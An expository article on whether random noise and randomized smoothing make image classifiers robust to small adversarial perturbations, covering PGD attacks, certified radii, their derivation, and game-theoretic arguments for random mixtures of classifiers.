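# Randomisation and smoothing as sources of robustness to small adversarial perturbations

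## Small adversarial perturbations and two ways of using noise

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image's pixel values that an attacker chooses so that a classifier labels the image wrongly. Ordinary neural networks are very sensitive to such changes. Researchers have proposed many defences since the early 2010s, but later attacks broke many of them. Some defences use random noise, either by classifying many noisy copies of an image and returning the most common label (smoothing), or by drawing noise once and returning the resulting label (randomisation). Supporters of both methods have reported models that keep much of their accuracy under attacks that defeat ordinary networks. Researchers disagree about how much of this robustness is real, and whether it comes from the averaging, the unpredictability of the noise or the weakness of the attacks used to test it.

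### What the attacker does

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the best-known example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an image network of the time, classified correctly, and moved every input value up or down by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. No person could see the change, but the network labelled the altered photograph a gibbon (recounted in Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022, *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*).

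Changes this small can work because there are so many of them. Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying each of n input values by a weight and adding up the results. An attacker who shifts every value by ε, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative, raises the score by ε × m × n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. The effect on the score therefore grows with the number of values, and a colour photograph has more than a hundred thousand.

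Random noise of the same size as an adversarial perturbation does far less damage because its effects on the network's output mostly cancel. For the same reason, training on random noise does little to protect a network from adversarial inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with random noise added to every pixel, and it still misclassified 86 to 90% of their adversarial inputs, about as many as a network trained without noise (89.4%). Adversarial training, which uses adversarial inputs themselves as training data, cut the figure to 17.9%. The random noise in these experiments was no larger than the attacker's changes. Smoothing usually uses much larger noise, so the result does not show how well smoothing can work.

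The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, as measured by a chosen norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 allows an attacker to change one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*). Shifting every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by one level is a change of only 1/255 in ℓ∞ but about 1.5 in ℓ2.

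Most work on these defences assumes a white-box attack. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines this as an attack by someone with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data, and says that assuming this much knowledge tests a defence against the worst case. But if the defence is random, the attacker knows the model, its weights and the distribution of the noise, but not the particular noise the model will draw.

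The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made central in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The attacker starts from a random point within the budget and repeats one step:

x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign(∇L(x′, y)) )

Here L is the model's loss, a number that is high when the model does badly on the true label y. Its gradient ∇L gives the direction to move each input value to raise the loss. The attacker moves every value by a small amount α in that direction, and the projection Π brings the result back inside the budget if it falls outside. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack by Goodfellow and colleagues, takes only one such step, of size ε.

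A network's measured accuracy depends heavily on the strength of the attack. Mądry and colleagues used adversarial training on a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, and it labelled 87.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8 brightness levels, the same network's accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget, is therefore only an upper limit on the model's accuracy under the best possible attack with that budget.

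### Adversarial risk

The theoretical quantity behind these measurements is adversarial risk: the expected error when the attacker finds the worst perturbation within the budget for every input. For a deterministic classifier h, which always gives the same input the same label, each input counts as 1 if any allowed perturbation δ produces a wrong label and as 0 otherwise:

R(h) = E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1{h(x + δ) ≠ y} ]

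A randomised classifier has no fixed label to check. It assigns each input a probability for every label and draws one. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, define its loss at a point as the probability of drawing a wrong label there, so that

R(h) = E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of (1 − P[h(x + δ) = y]) ]

In this definition, the attacker must choose a single δ before the model makes its random draw. An input that the model misclassifies on 30% of draws counts as 0.3 of an error, and the total error is a long-run average over draws.

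### A vote and a single draw

Take a base classifier f, an ordinary network, and Gaussian noise η with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The smoothed classifier returns the winner of a vote:

g(x) = the class c for which P[f(x + η) = c] is largest

The randomised classifier built from the same f and noise distribution draws one η and returns f(x + η). *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2021) studies classifiers of this kind. Other designs add noise to the network's weights, or pick one of several fixed models at random for each query (a randomised ensemble).

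The smoothed classifier g and the randomised classifier, which uses a single draw, depend on the same probabilities, but g's loss depends only on which class wins the majority, while the randomised classifier's loss is the share of noisy copies that f labels wrongly. Suppose there are two classes, and at the attacker's best point f labels 60% of the noisy copies correctly. The smoothed classifier then has a loss of 0 and the randomised one a loss of 0.4. If the attacker can push the share down to 40%, the smoothed classifier's loss rises to 1, while the randomised one's rises only to 0.6.

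In principle g is deterministic, because the class probabilities are fixed and so is the class with the largest one. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so in practice the vote uses a sample. Cohen and colleagues classify n noisy copies and return the leading class if it is far enough ahead; otherwise the procedure abstains. They set the threshold so that the chance of returning any class other than g(x) is at most a chosen α. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with α at 0.1%, the procedure abstained on 12% of inputs at n = 100, 4% at n = 1,000 and 1% at n = 10,000. The output depends less on the random draw as the sample grows. With only one copy and no option to abstain, the procedure is the randomised classifier.

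Much of the dispute comes from confusing the two methods. The usual name for the voting method, "randomized smoothing", adds to the confusion because the method's ideal output is not random. Pinot and colleagues also define a deterministic classifier as a special case of a randomised one, with all its probability on one label. So a proof that a smoothed classifier resists small changes is not evidence that unpredictability helps, and breaking a defence that uses a single random draw does not show that voting fails.

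A classifier is non-smooth, in the sense that matters here, if its label or score can change abruptly between nearby inputs. Lécuyer and colleagues, in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018), trace adversarial vulnerability to the lack of any limit on how much a network's scores can change when the input changes slightly. Averaging over noise limits how quickly the class probabilities can change, although the label given by g still switches abruptly at some boundary. Cohen and colleagues cite a general result that Φ⁻¹(p), the probability p of a class re-expressed on the scale of a standard normal distribution, can change by at most ‖δ‖/σ. With σ = 0.5, if the base classifier assigns a class to 90% of the noisy copies, it must still assign that class to at least 78% of them after any perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.25. This limit holds however abruptly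 the base classifier's output changes. It also holds when classifying a single noisy copy, because the class probabilities are the same.

### The shape of the curve and its height

Graceful degradation is a gradual rather than sudden fall in robust accuracy as the perturbation budget ε grows. For a deterministic classifier, *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) describes robust accuracy at ε as the share of test inputs whose nearest error is further away than ε. Accuracy therefore falls sharply when many inputs have their nearest error at about the same distance, and gradually when the distances are spread out.

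On a single input, a deterministic classifier, including a smoothed one, switches abruptly from right to wrong as the perturbation grows, so its accuracy curve is gradual only when averaged over many inputs. A randomised classifier's curve can decline gradually even on a single input, because the probability of the correct label can fall gradually. A gradual curve for a randomised model may therefore reflect the use of this probability as the score as much as any greater distance to the nearest error.

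The curve's shape is separate from its height. Suppose one model scores 95% on clean inputs and 45% at some budget, while another scores 70% and 50%. The second degrades more gracefully, losing 20 points rather than 50, but it is less accurate over the smaller budgets. Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, measure the shape alone by dividing accuracy at each ε by accuracy at the start of the interval, then averaging the rescaled curve over the interval. A model that loses no accuracy scores 1, but so would a program that labelled every CIFAR-10 picture "cat", which would be 10% accurate at every ε, so a claim of graceful degradation means little without the clean accuracy.

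Many papers don't show how accuracy changes with the budget. Of 22 papers on adversarial robustness at three large machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 reported results at only one budget, according to *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020). The choice of budget affects how defences rank. When Scionis and colleagues moved it away from the usual benchmark value, 17 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by at least five places under ℓ2. Results at a single budget can also hide a sudden loss of accuracy at larger ones. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier to withstand ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, and its accuracy held up to that budget but dropped sharply just beyond it.

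The full curve of accuracy against perturbation size also helps check the attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini et al., 2019) recommends extending the curve until accuracy reaches zero. An attacker who can change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any image into the same flat grey, and no classifier can recover the label from that. If a model still appears accurate at that perturbation size, the attack has failed.

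### From random resizing to guarantees

The use of noise at inference, when a trained model is answering queries, began as a heuristic. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) resized each incoming image to a random size, padded it with zeros at a random position, and classified the single resulting image. There were 12,528 possible patterns of resizing and padding. They tested on 5,000 ImageNet pictures that their networks all classified correctly. A strong iterative attack, computed against Inception-v3 without the random layers, reduced its accuracy to 0%. With the random layers added in front, the network classified 96.9% of the same altered pictures correctly, and 97.3% of the clean ones. Xie, Zhang and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks overfit to the exact network they target, so a small unforeseen shift of the image makes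 them fail.

That test favoured the defence because the attacker did not know about the random layers. Xie and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the layers and prepared against a few fixed patterns, but they considered an attack on all the patterns at once computationally impossible. Within months, Athalye and colleagues got past the defence in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They used expectation over transformation, which optimises the perturbation over the whole distribution of random transformations.

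Researchers also proved guarantees at about the same time. Lécuyer and colleagues put a layer of noise inside the network, ran each input through it many times and chose the label by the average score. They used differential privacy, a theory of how much one record can influence a published result, to prove limits on how far a perturbation could move that average. Cohen and colleagues then proved the tightest possible guarantee for votes under Gaussian noise. It gives a distance, called the certified radius, within which no perturbation can change the winning label. One of their ImageNet models classified 67% of clean test pictures correctly, and for 49% of test pictures its answer was guaranteed to be correct under every perturbation of ℓ2 length below 0.5. NIST now lists smoothing, adversarial training and formal verification as the three kinds of defence that have proved resilient, and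 notes that smoothing reduces accuracy.

### Three views of what the noise does

On one view, the robustness comes from averaging. Large random perturbations mask the small adversarial one, and the vote depends on how f behaves across a whole region, which an attacker with a small budget can barely shift. Randomness is then just a practical way to compute an average, so on this view, reusing the same noise samples for every query should lose very little.

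Others attribute the robustness to the noise being unpredictable, in which case fixing the noise would reduce protection. An attacker who must choose a perturbation before the noise is drawn has to find one that works against many possible models. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues describe situations in which each model has a weakness but no single perturbation exploits them all.

Sceptics think randomness mainly weakens the tests. On this view, noisy gradients make attacks such as PGD less effective, so the measured accuracy is too high and a more patient attacker would bring it down. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) argues that white-box defences should avoid randomness where possible, because a deterministic version is easier to test and a truly robust defence loses nothing by becoming deterministic. Sceptics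 would also expect measured accuracy to fall once the noise is fixed, but they would expect a strong enough attack on the random version to lower it just as far.

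## The view that averaging over noise protects

Smoothing adds noise far larger than the perturbations it defends against. On a 224 × 224 colour image, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 has an ℓ2 length of about 194, while Cohen and colleagues study perturbations of length 0.5 to 3. This comparison makes the defence look stronger than it is, because the noise has no preferred direction. Its typical size along any single direction, including the attacker's, is only σ.

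The protection therefore depends on the length of the perturbation relative to σ. Let p be the probability that the base classifier labels a noisy copy of the input x correctly, and let r be the ℓ2 length of the perturbation δ. The limit on changes in Φ⁻¹(p) described earlier means that, whatever direction the attacker chooses, the probability after the attack is at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The case for averaging rests on this bound.

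### Why the probability can only change slowly

*Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) begins with uniform rather than Gaussian noise. Suppose the input x is a single number and the noise is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. The noisy copies of x fill an interval of length 2. The noisy copies of x + 0.2 fill the same interval shifted by 0.2, so the two intervals share 90% of their length. The base classifier receives only the noisy copy, so in the shared part it behaves the same way whichever input the copy came from. The attacker can gain only from the 10% of copies outside the shared part. If p was 0.9 at x, it is at least 0.8 at x + 0.2.

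Gaussian noise has no sharp edge, so the two clouds of noisy copies overlap everywhere, but some points are likelier under one cloud than under the other. At a point z, the density of the cloud around x + δ divided by the density of the cloud around x is

exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − r²/2σ² )

This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of the attack. The further z lies in that direction, the more likely it is to be a copy of the perturbed input rather than of x.

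The next step is to find the worst possible base classifier. Among all classifiers that label a share p of the noisy copies of x correctly, this is the one that labels the fewest noisy copies of x + δ correctly. Lee and colleagues hold p fixed and choose the points where the classifier is right. It does worst on the copies of x + δ if it is right only at the points where they are least likely relative to copies of x. These points lie furthest in the direction opposite to δ, so the worst classifier is correct on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ and wrong on the other.

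No other classifier with the same p can do worse. Any other must be wrong on some region behind the boundary and right on a region beyond it that contains an equal share of the copies of x. The region beyond the boundary contains more of the copies of x + δ than the region behind it does, so this swap can only raise the share of perturbed copies that the classifier labels correctly.

If a share p of the copies of x falls behind the boundary, the boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) ahead of x. The perturbation moves the centre of the cloud forward by r, leaving a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) − r. Dividing this distance by σ and applying Φ gives the share of copies still behind the boundary, which is the formula above for the bound.

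Cohen and colleagues base their proof on a 1933 result by Neyman and Pearson about the best way to tell two distributions apart. Any base classifier can serve as such a test if the label it gives one noisy copy is used to guess whether that copy came from x or from x + δ. With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, the best possible test with a false-alarm rate of 10% detects the perturbed input only 22% of the time. A classifier that mislabels 10% of the copies of x therefore cannot mislabel more than 22% of the copies of x + δ, since it would then outperform the best possible test. This limit holds for any choice of weights, because the noise has destroyed the information that a larger change in p would need.

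### The same limit as a slope

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, derive the bound in a second way, by limiting how steeply p can fall as the input moves. They first prove that p is Lipschitz, meaning that its rate of change has a fixed ceiling, in this case √(2/π)/σ, or about 1.6 per unit of distance when σ = 0.5. This guarantee is weak because it allows p to fall from 0.9 to 0.5 over a distance of 0.25, and even an input with p = 1 would be guaranteed safe only up to a distance of 0.31.

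Their second limit on how fast p can fall depends on p itself. Of all base classifiers with the same p, the one whose p falls fastest again has a flat boundary, and its p falls at a rate of φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. With σ = 0.5, that rate is 0.80 per unit of distance when p is 0.5, 0.35 when p is 0.9 and 0.05 when p is 0.99. An attacker who faces a lopsided vote therefore makes slow progress at first and speeds up as the vote gets closer.

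Replacing p with Φ⁻¹(p) stretches the scale near 0 and 1 by exactly enough to cancel this effect. The slope is then at most 1/σ everywhere, which gives the same bound without searching for the worst classifier at a given distance.

### The certified radius

With two classes, the vote is correct as long as p stays above one half. The bound guarantees this while Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ is positive, which gives the certified radius

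R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

In the earlier example, with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28. The guaranteed probability falls from 0.78 at r = 0.25 to 0.61 at r = 0.5, and reaches 0.5 at r ≈ 0.64. Beyond that distance the label is no longer guaranteed, but the probability still has a lower bound. At r = 0.75, a single noisy copy would be right at least 41% of the time.

With more than two classes, a rival's probability can rise while the correct one falls. Each can move by at most r/σ on the Φ⁻¹ scale, so the gap between them closes at up to twice that rate. If the leading class has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, the radius is

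R = (σ/2) ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

A class can therefore be safe with less than half of the votes. With σ = 0.5, a class with 40% of the votes has a radius of about 0.26 if the runner-up has 10%.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that this radius is the largest that p_A and p_B alone can guarantee. For any perturbation longer than R, there is a base classifier with the same p_A and p_B for which the perturbation changes the outcome of the vote. A larger guarantee requires knowing more about the base classifier. Lee and colleagues, for example, obtain tighter guarantees when it is a decision tree.

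### Protection without a certificate

The probability p is a property of the base classifier and the noise, so estimating it does not change it. Cohen and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet picture to certify it with 99.9% confidence, which took 110 seconds. They used as few as 100 copies to label a picture, which took 0.15 seconds. Both procedures use the same network and noise, so the bound on p applies to both.

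The certificate also tends to understate the protection, because the number of noisy copies sampled limits the radius it can certify. If a base classifier gives every input the same label, no perturbation can change the vote, yet 100 unanimous copies support a radius of only 1.5σ at 99.9% confidence, and 100,000 copies support about 3.8σ. This ceiling creates an artificial sharp drop in graphs of certified accuracy. For one of Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models, with σ = 0.25, certified accuracy declined from 77% at radius 0 to 25% at radius 0.75, and was zero at radius 1.0. The sampling procedure could not have certified any picture at radius 1.0, since its ceiling was 3.8 × 0.25, or 0.95.

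The number of copies does affect how reliable the label is. If an attack on a two-class problem has reduced p to 0.61, a single noisy copy gives the wrong label 39% of the time, a majority of 11 copies about 22% of the time, and a majority of 101 copies about 1% of the time. Even a system without certificates therefore needs enough copies to identify the leading class. With Cohen and colleagues' procedure, an attacker who cannot change the winning label may still force frequent abstentions.

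The bound also extends to the average error over a whole test set, but this gives no guarantee for any individual picture. If a noisy copy produces an error with probability e, a perturbation of length r can raise that probability to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) + r/σ). Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) prove in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* that this limit is a concave function of e, meaning that its graph bends downwards. The average of the limits for many pictures is therefore no higher than the limit calculated from their average error probability.

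Suppose a base classifier mislabels 10% of the noisy copies of clean test pictures, averaged over the test set, and that σ is 0.5. An attacker who picks the worst perturbation for each picture separately can raise this average, which is the adversarial risk of the randomised classifier, to at most 22% with a budget of 0.25 and 39% with a budget of 0.5. A vote can be wrong only where at least half of the single copies are wrong, so its adversarial risk is at most twice as high, or 44% at a budget of 0.25. Anyone can estimate the initial 10% by classifying one noisy copy of each picture in a large test set.

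Zargarbashi and colleagues use the averaging argument to replace individual certificates with a check that needs less computation. A picture can pass the check even if an attack has changed its label, but the expected share of inputs with this error is at most 5%. On ImageNet, for perturbations of up to 0.14, the check needed one pass through the network, while individual certification needed 1,950. With the check, 56% of pictures passed, compared with 70% for individual certification.

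This guarantee requires every noisy copy to be counted in the vote. Some systems discard copies on which the base classifier is not confident and hold the vote among the rest. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, show that the usual formula can then give a radius that is too large. In their one-dimensional example, with σ = 1, the leading label wins 57.6% of the surviving votes. The formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the winning label changes after a distance of only 0.10. The leading label held just 18% of all the noisy copies, and the bound limits how much an attacker can change that 18%, but not the share of surviving votes, because the attacker also changes how many copies survive. A fixed step that cleans up every copy before classification does not cause this problem, because it is effectively part of the base classifier.

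### Better than the worst case

The bound assumes the worst case, a base classifier whose decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to the perturbation. Any other base classifier with the same p does at least as well, and some do much better. Averaging helps most when the base classifier's errors lie in thin regions.

A base classifier may be right everywhere except in a thin, flat slab that passes close to x. An attacker can fool it with a short step into the slab. After smoothing, the wrong class wins the vote only if the slab contains more than half of the noisy copies, which is impossible for a slab thinner than about 1.35σ, wherever the attacker moves the input. With σ = 0.5, voting eliminates the effect of any single slab up to 0.67 thick. Cohen and colleagues use an example of this kind to show how pessimistic a certificate can be. If such a slab contains just under half of the noisy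 copies of x, the certified radius is close to zero, but no perturbation of any size changes the vote.

Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, give another reason why smoothed models may be more robust than the bound guarantees. The worst-case classifier switches from completely right to completely wrong at its boundary. A network whose scores can change only at a limited rate cannot make that jump, so a better bound applies. The improvement is largest for inputs with a low p and nearly vanishes when p or σ is large.

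By their measurements, much of this extra smoothness comes from training. They searched near test inputs for the places where a 110-layer network's output changed fastest. The highest rate was 235 per unit of distance for a network trained without noise, 27 for one trained with σ = 0.12, and 3.8 for one trained with σ = 1.0. The search may have missed steeper places, so these figures are estimates. They describe the base networks before any vote, so noise-augmented training had already made the networks far smoother. Comparing a smoothed model with an ordinary network therefore mixes the effect of that training with the effect of averaging.

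Weak attacks also account for part of the apparent advantage over the bound. Delattre and colleagues acknowledge that they did not attack the smoothed classifier directly and probably overestimated its accuracy. When Salman and colleagues attacked Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models, accuracy fell towards the certified level as they averaged the attack's gradients over more noisy copies. The decline levelled off at 128 copies. The remaining gap could come from base classifiers that are better than the worst case or from attacks that are still too weak.

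### A linear classifier gains nothing

Averaging over noise does not always add robustness, and a two-class linear classifier is a simple counterexample. It computes w·x + b and returns one label if the result is positive and the other if it is negative. Because its boundary is flat and Gaussian noise is symmetric, a noisy copy of any input off the boundary is more likely than not to fall on the same side as the input. Cohen and colleagues prove that the vote over noisy copies therefore returns the same label as the base classifier for every such input, at every noise level.

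The certificate is still correct. If x lies at a distance m from the boundary, p is Φ(m/σ), and the formula for the radius gives σΦ⁻¹(Φ(m/σ)) = m. With m = 0.5, a noise level of 0.25 gives p ≈ 0.98 and a noise level of 1.0 gives p ≈ 0.69, but the radius is 0.5 in both cases. The plain classifier was already safe up to that distance, so a positive certified radius alone is not evidence that smoothing has made a model more robust.

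A single noisy copy does change the results. The table gives error rates for an input with m = 0.5 and σ = 0.5 when the attacker moves it straight towards the boundary.

| Length of perturbation | Plain classifier | Exact vote | One noisy copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 0% | 31% |
| 0.5 | on the boundary | on the boundary | 50% |
| 0.75 | 100% | 100% | 69% |

The randomised classifier loses accuracy gradually as perturbations grow, while the accuracy of the other two collapses at 0.5. But it is less accurate than they are at every length below 0.5, including zero. Its losses and gains are symmetrical around 0.5. For example, it is 31 percentage points less accurate than the plain classifier at 0.25 and 31 points more accurate at 0.75. The noise has only shifted errors from large perturbations to small ones, without moving the boundary.

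More noise makes the curve flatter still. With σ = 5, the randomised classifier errs 46% of the time on the clean input and 52% at 0.75. Its error rises only six points because it was close to guessing from the start. A slow decline in accuracy can therefore come entirely from noise that has made the classifier worse.

### Where the margin comes from

How far the linear example applies to neural networks depends on the shape of their boundaries. Ford, Gilmer and Cubuk (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, compared networks with a flat-boundary model. In that model, if a share μ of the noisy copies of an image is mislabelled, the boundary lies −σΦ⁻¹(μ) from the image. They plotted two-dimensional slices of input space, each passing through a clean image, an error found with random noise and an error found with PGD. In two of these slices the boundary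 looked roughly flat. The PGD errors there were 0.159 and 0.189 from the clean image, while the distances predicted by the flat model were 0.081 and 0.246.

These slices suggest that an adversarial error can belong to a large region that random noise also reaches, rather than to a thin pocket. Voting does little to correct errors in a large region with a flat edge. Two slices are too few to show how common such regions are, and a boundary that looks flat in a slice may curve in the many directions the slice leaves out. If these regions are typical, though, a network becomes more robust mainly by making fewer errors in noise, which moves the boundary farther from the input. Ford and colleagues attribute most of the gain from adversarial training on CIFAR-10 to this effect.

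The smoothing bound limits how quickly p can change, but it does not ensure that p is high. The limit is the same for good and bad base classifiers, and a wrong majority can be as hard to overturn as a right one. Slow change in p protects the label only where the margin, the distance between p and a tied vote on the Φ⁻¹ scale, is large. If p is 0.55 and σ is 0.5, the bound still holds, but the certified radius is only 0.06.

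Ordinary training often fails to produce that margin. At moderately high σ, noisy pictures look almost nothing like clean ones, so there is no particular reason to expect a network trained only on clean pictures to label them correctly. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their base classifiers with noise of the same σ that they used for the vote. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) notes that smoothing applies to any base classifier in theory but in practice needs one that can handle noise.

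Better training can raise the margin further without any change to the vote. Salman and colleagues created adversarial inputs designed to fool the smoothed classifier, then trained base classifiers on those inputs with Gaussian noise added. Using the same network designs and certification method as Cohen and colleagues, they raised the best certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 from 49% to 56%. They attribute the whole improvement to better base classifiers.

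## The view that unpredictability itself protects

An attacker facing a randomised classifier must choose a perturbation before the defender draws the model or the noise. Supporters of random classifiers argue that this order protects the defender, because a perturbation that fools one model may fail on another.

The argument is similar to one about the game of matching pennies, in which two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. A player who always shows heads will lose to an opponent who notices, but a player who tosses the coin loses only half the time, whatever the opponent does. A defender is in the same position if two models both label an input correctly and an attacker can fool either of them, but no perturbation within the budget fools both. The attacker always wins if the defender always uses the same model, but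 no perturbation works more than half the time if the defender chooses by tossing a fair coin. A biased coin protects less, because if the first model answers 90% of queries, an attacker who targets it succeeds 90% of the time.

### Random filters against spam

The idea is older than the research on image perturbations. In *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, Vorobeychik and Li (2014) studied filters for spam and malware. They cite work from 2008 that added noise to a classifier's boundary, and a 2012 result that a defender with two equally accurate classifiers should choose between them at random with equal probability. Their own analysis allows the two classifiers to differ in accuracy.

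In their model, the attacker learns the filters from past decisions and prepares an input that gets past one of them. If the defender happens to use the other filter, the input gets through with probability 1 − Δ, where Δ is the share of inputs on which the two filters disagree. If the defender uses the targeted filter with probability p, the attack succeeds with probability

p + (1 − p)(1 − Δ) = 1 − Δ + pΔ

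The attacker targets whichever filter the defender is more likely to use, so the defender's best choice is p = 1/2, whatever the filters' error rates. Vorobeychik and Li find that when attackers cannot tailor their inputs to a filter, the defender should usually use the more accurate one. Adversarial perturbations are tailored attacks, so they belong to the case where randomising helps.

By the same formula, the benefit of randomising can be small. Two filters with two possible labels disagree only where one of them is wrong, so Δ is at most the sum of their error rates. If each is wrong on 5% of inputs, Δ is at most 10% and the attack still succeeds at least 95% of the time. In experiments on email from the company Enron, randomising between two filters made the defender's rule harder to reconstruct, but the benefit shrank as the filters were trained on more data and became more alike. Similarity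 between models is also the main obstacle for random mixtures of neural networks.

### A game with no stable pair of choices

*Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) analyses small perturbations as a game between a defender and an attacker. The defender picks a binary classifier, and the attacker picks a rule that moves each labelled input by at most ε. The error rate on the moved inputs is the defender's loss and the attacker's gain. A pure Nash equilibrium is a classifier and an attack where neither player could do better by changing only their own choice.

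If the attacker faces no penalty for changing inputs, a classifier and an attack can each be the best response to the other. Suppose the inputs are single numbers and the two classes form overlapping bell curves. The attacker moves every input towards the other class by the full budget. Both curves shift by the same amount, so the best dividing point stays where it was and neither player has a reason to change.

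Pinot and colleagues consider this attacker unrealistic, since many of the moves achieve nothing. They penalise the attacker by λ times either the share of inputs moved or the average distance moved, and prove that no pure equilibrium exists for any λ between 0 and 1. The attacker now moves only the inputs that are close enough to the boundary to cross it. The class that used to dominate a strip along the boundary is then missing from that strip, so the defender's best reply is to change the label given there. This in turn changes which attack is best.

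The lack of an equilibrium shows only that the player who moves second has an advantage. Pinot and colleagues prove in a second theorem that a random classifier can be better than any deterministic one. For any deterministic classifier h₁, let h₂ be the best classifier against the best attack on h₁. A mixture that uses h₁ with probability α and h₂ otherwise has a lower loss than h₁ alone, after subtracting the attacker's penalty, even if the attacker adapts to the mixture. The theorem requires α to be larger than both λ and 1 − λ.

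This requirement greatly weakens the result, because the defender must use h₂ with a probability below λ. When λ is the penalty for moving an input, an attack that fools only h₂ has a probability of success smaller than the penalty, so the attacker has no reason to try it. The defender gains the protection of h₂ without being exposed to its weaknesses. But if λ is 0.01, the defender can use h₂ for fewer than one query in a hundred. The usual definition of adversarial risk includes no penalty for the attacker, so λ is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing.

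Meunier and colleagues showed in 2021 that the game between attacker and defender has an equilibrium if the classifier is allowed to be random, as Gnecco Heredia and colleagues recount. This does not prove that randomness is necessary, because a deterministic classifier may do equally well, and always does when there are two classes and no restriction on the kind of classifier. Randomness can therefore reduce adversarial risk only if the defender is limited to certain classifiers, such as networks of a given size, or if the task has more than two classes.

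### What the attacker loses by not knowing the draw

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an exact formula for the benefit of a mixture. At a given input, let v be the probability that the defender draws a model that some allowed perturbation can fool. An attacker who saw the draw before acting would succeed with probability v. An attacker who has to act before the draw must pick a single perturbation, and the best one fools the drawn model with probability m, which is at most v. The matching penny gap is the difference, v − m.

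Averaged over all inputs, v equals the average adversarial risk of the individual models, weighted by how often the defender draws each one. The average of m is the adversarial risk of the mixture. It follows that

risk of the mixture = average risk of its models − average matching penny gap

The gap is never negative, so a mixture is at least as robust as its models are on average. The mixture is more robust than its best model only if the gap is larger than the difference between the models' average risk and the best model's risk. Adding a much weaker model therefore usually does harm.

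The formula also covers random noise, because each draw of noise η turns a base classifier f into a different model, f(x + η). If f is linear, all these models have parallel boundaries, so the same direction is best for attacking them all. The attacker therefore loses nothing by not knowing the noise, and the gap is zero.

At the other extreme, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues describe a mixture that is perfectly robust even though an attacker can fool every model in it. The data consist of a single input. Each model has a straight boundary that just touches the circle of radius ε around that input, and the defender picks the point of contact at random. An attacker who can move the input by up to ε can fool any one model by moving it to that model's point of contact, so each model has an adversarial risk of 1. But any given perturbation reaches at most one of the infinitely many boundaries,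 so the mixture's adversarial risk is 0.

This mixture's error also rises gradually as perturbations get longer. In two dimensions, a perturbation of length 1.1ε fools 14% of the models and one of length 2ε fools 33%, while each model on its own fails completely at ε. No perturbation, however long, fools as many as half of them, so a majority vote among the same models would never be wrong. Averaging therefore works better than a random draw even in this extreme case.

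### Four points and two straight lines

In a smaller example from the same paper, the defender may use only linear classifiers, and a mixture of two has lower error under attack than any single one. The data are four points in a plane, and the attack budget is 1. The table gives the error at each point under the best attack, for two linear classifiers and for a mixture that uses each with probability 1/2.

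| Point | Class | Share of data | First model | Second model | Even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | positive | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−2.7, 1.1) | negative | 1/6 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| (2.7, 1.1) | negative | 1/6 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| (0, −2) | negative | 1/6 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Risk | | | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

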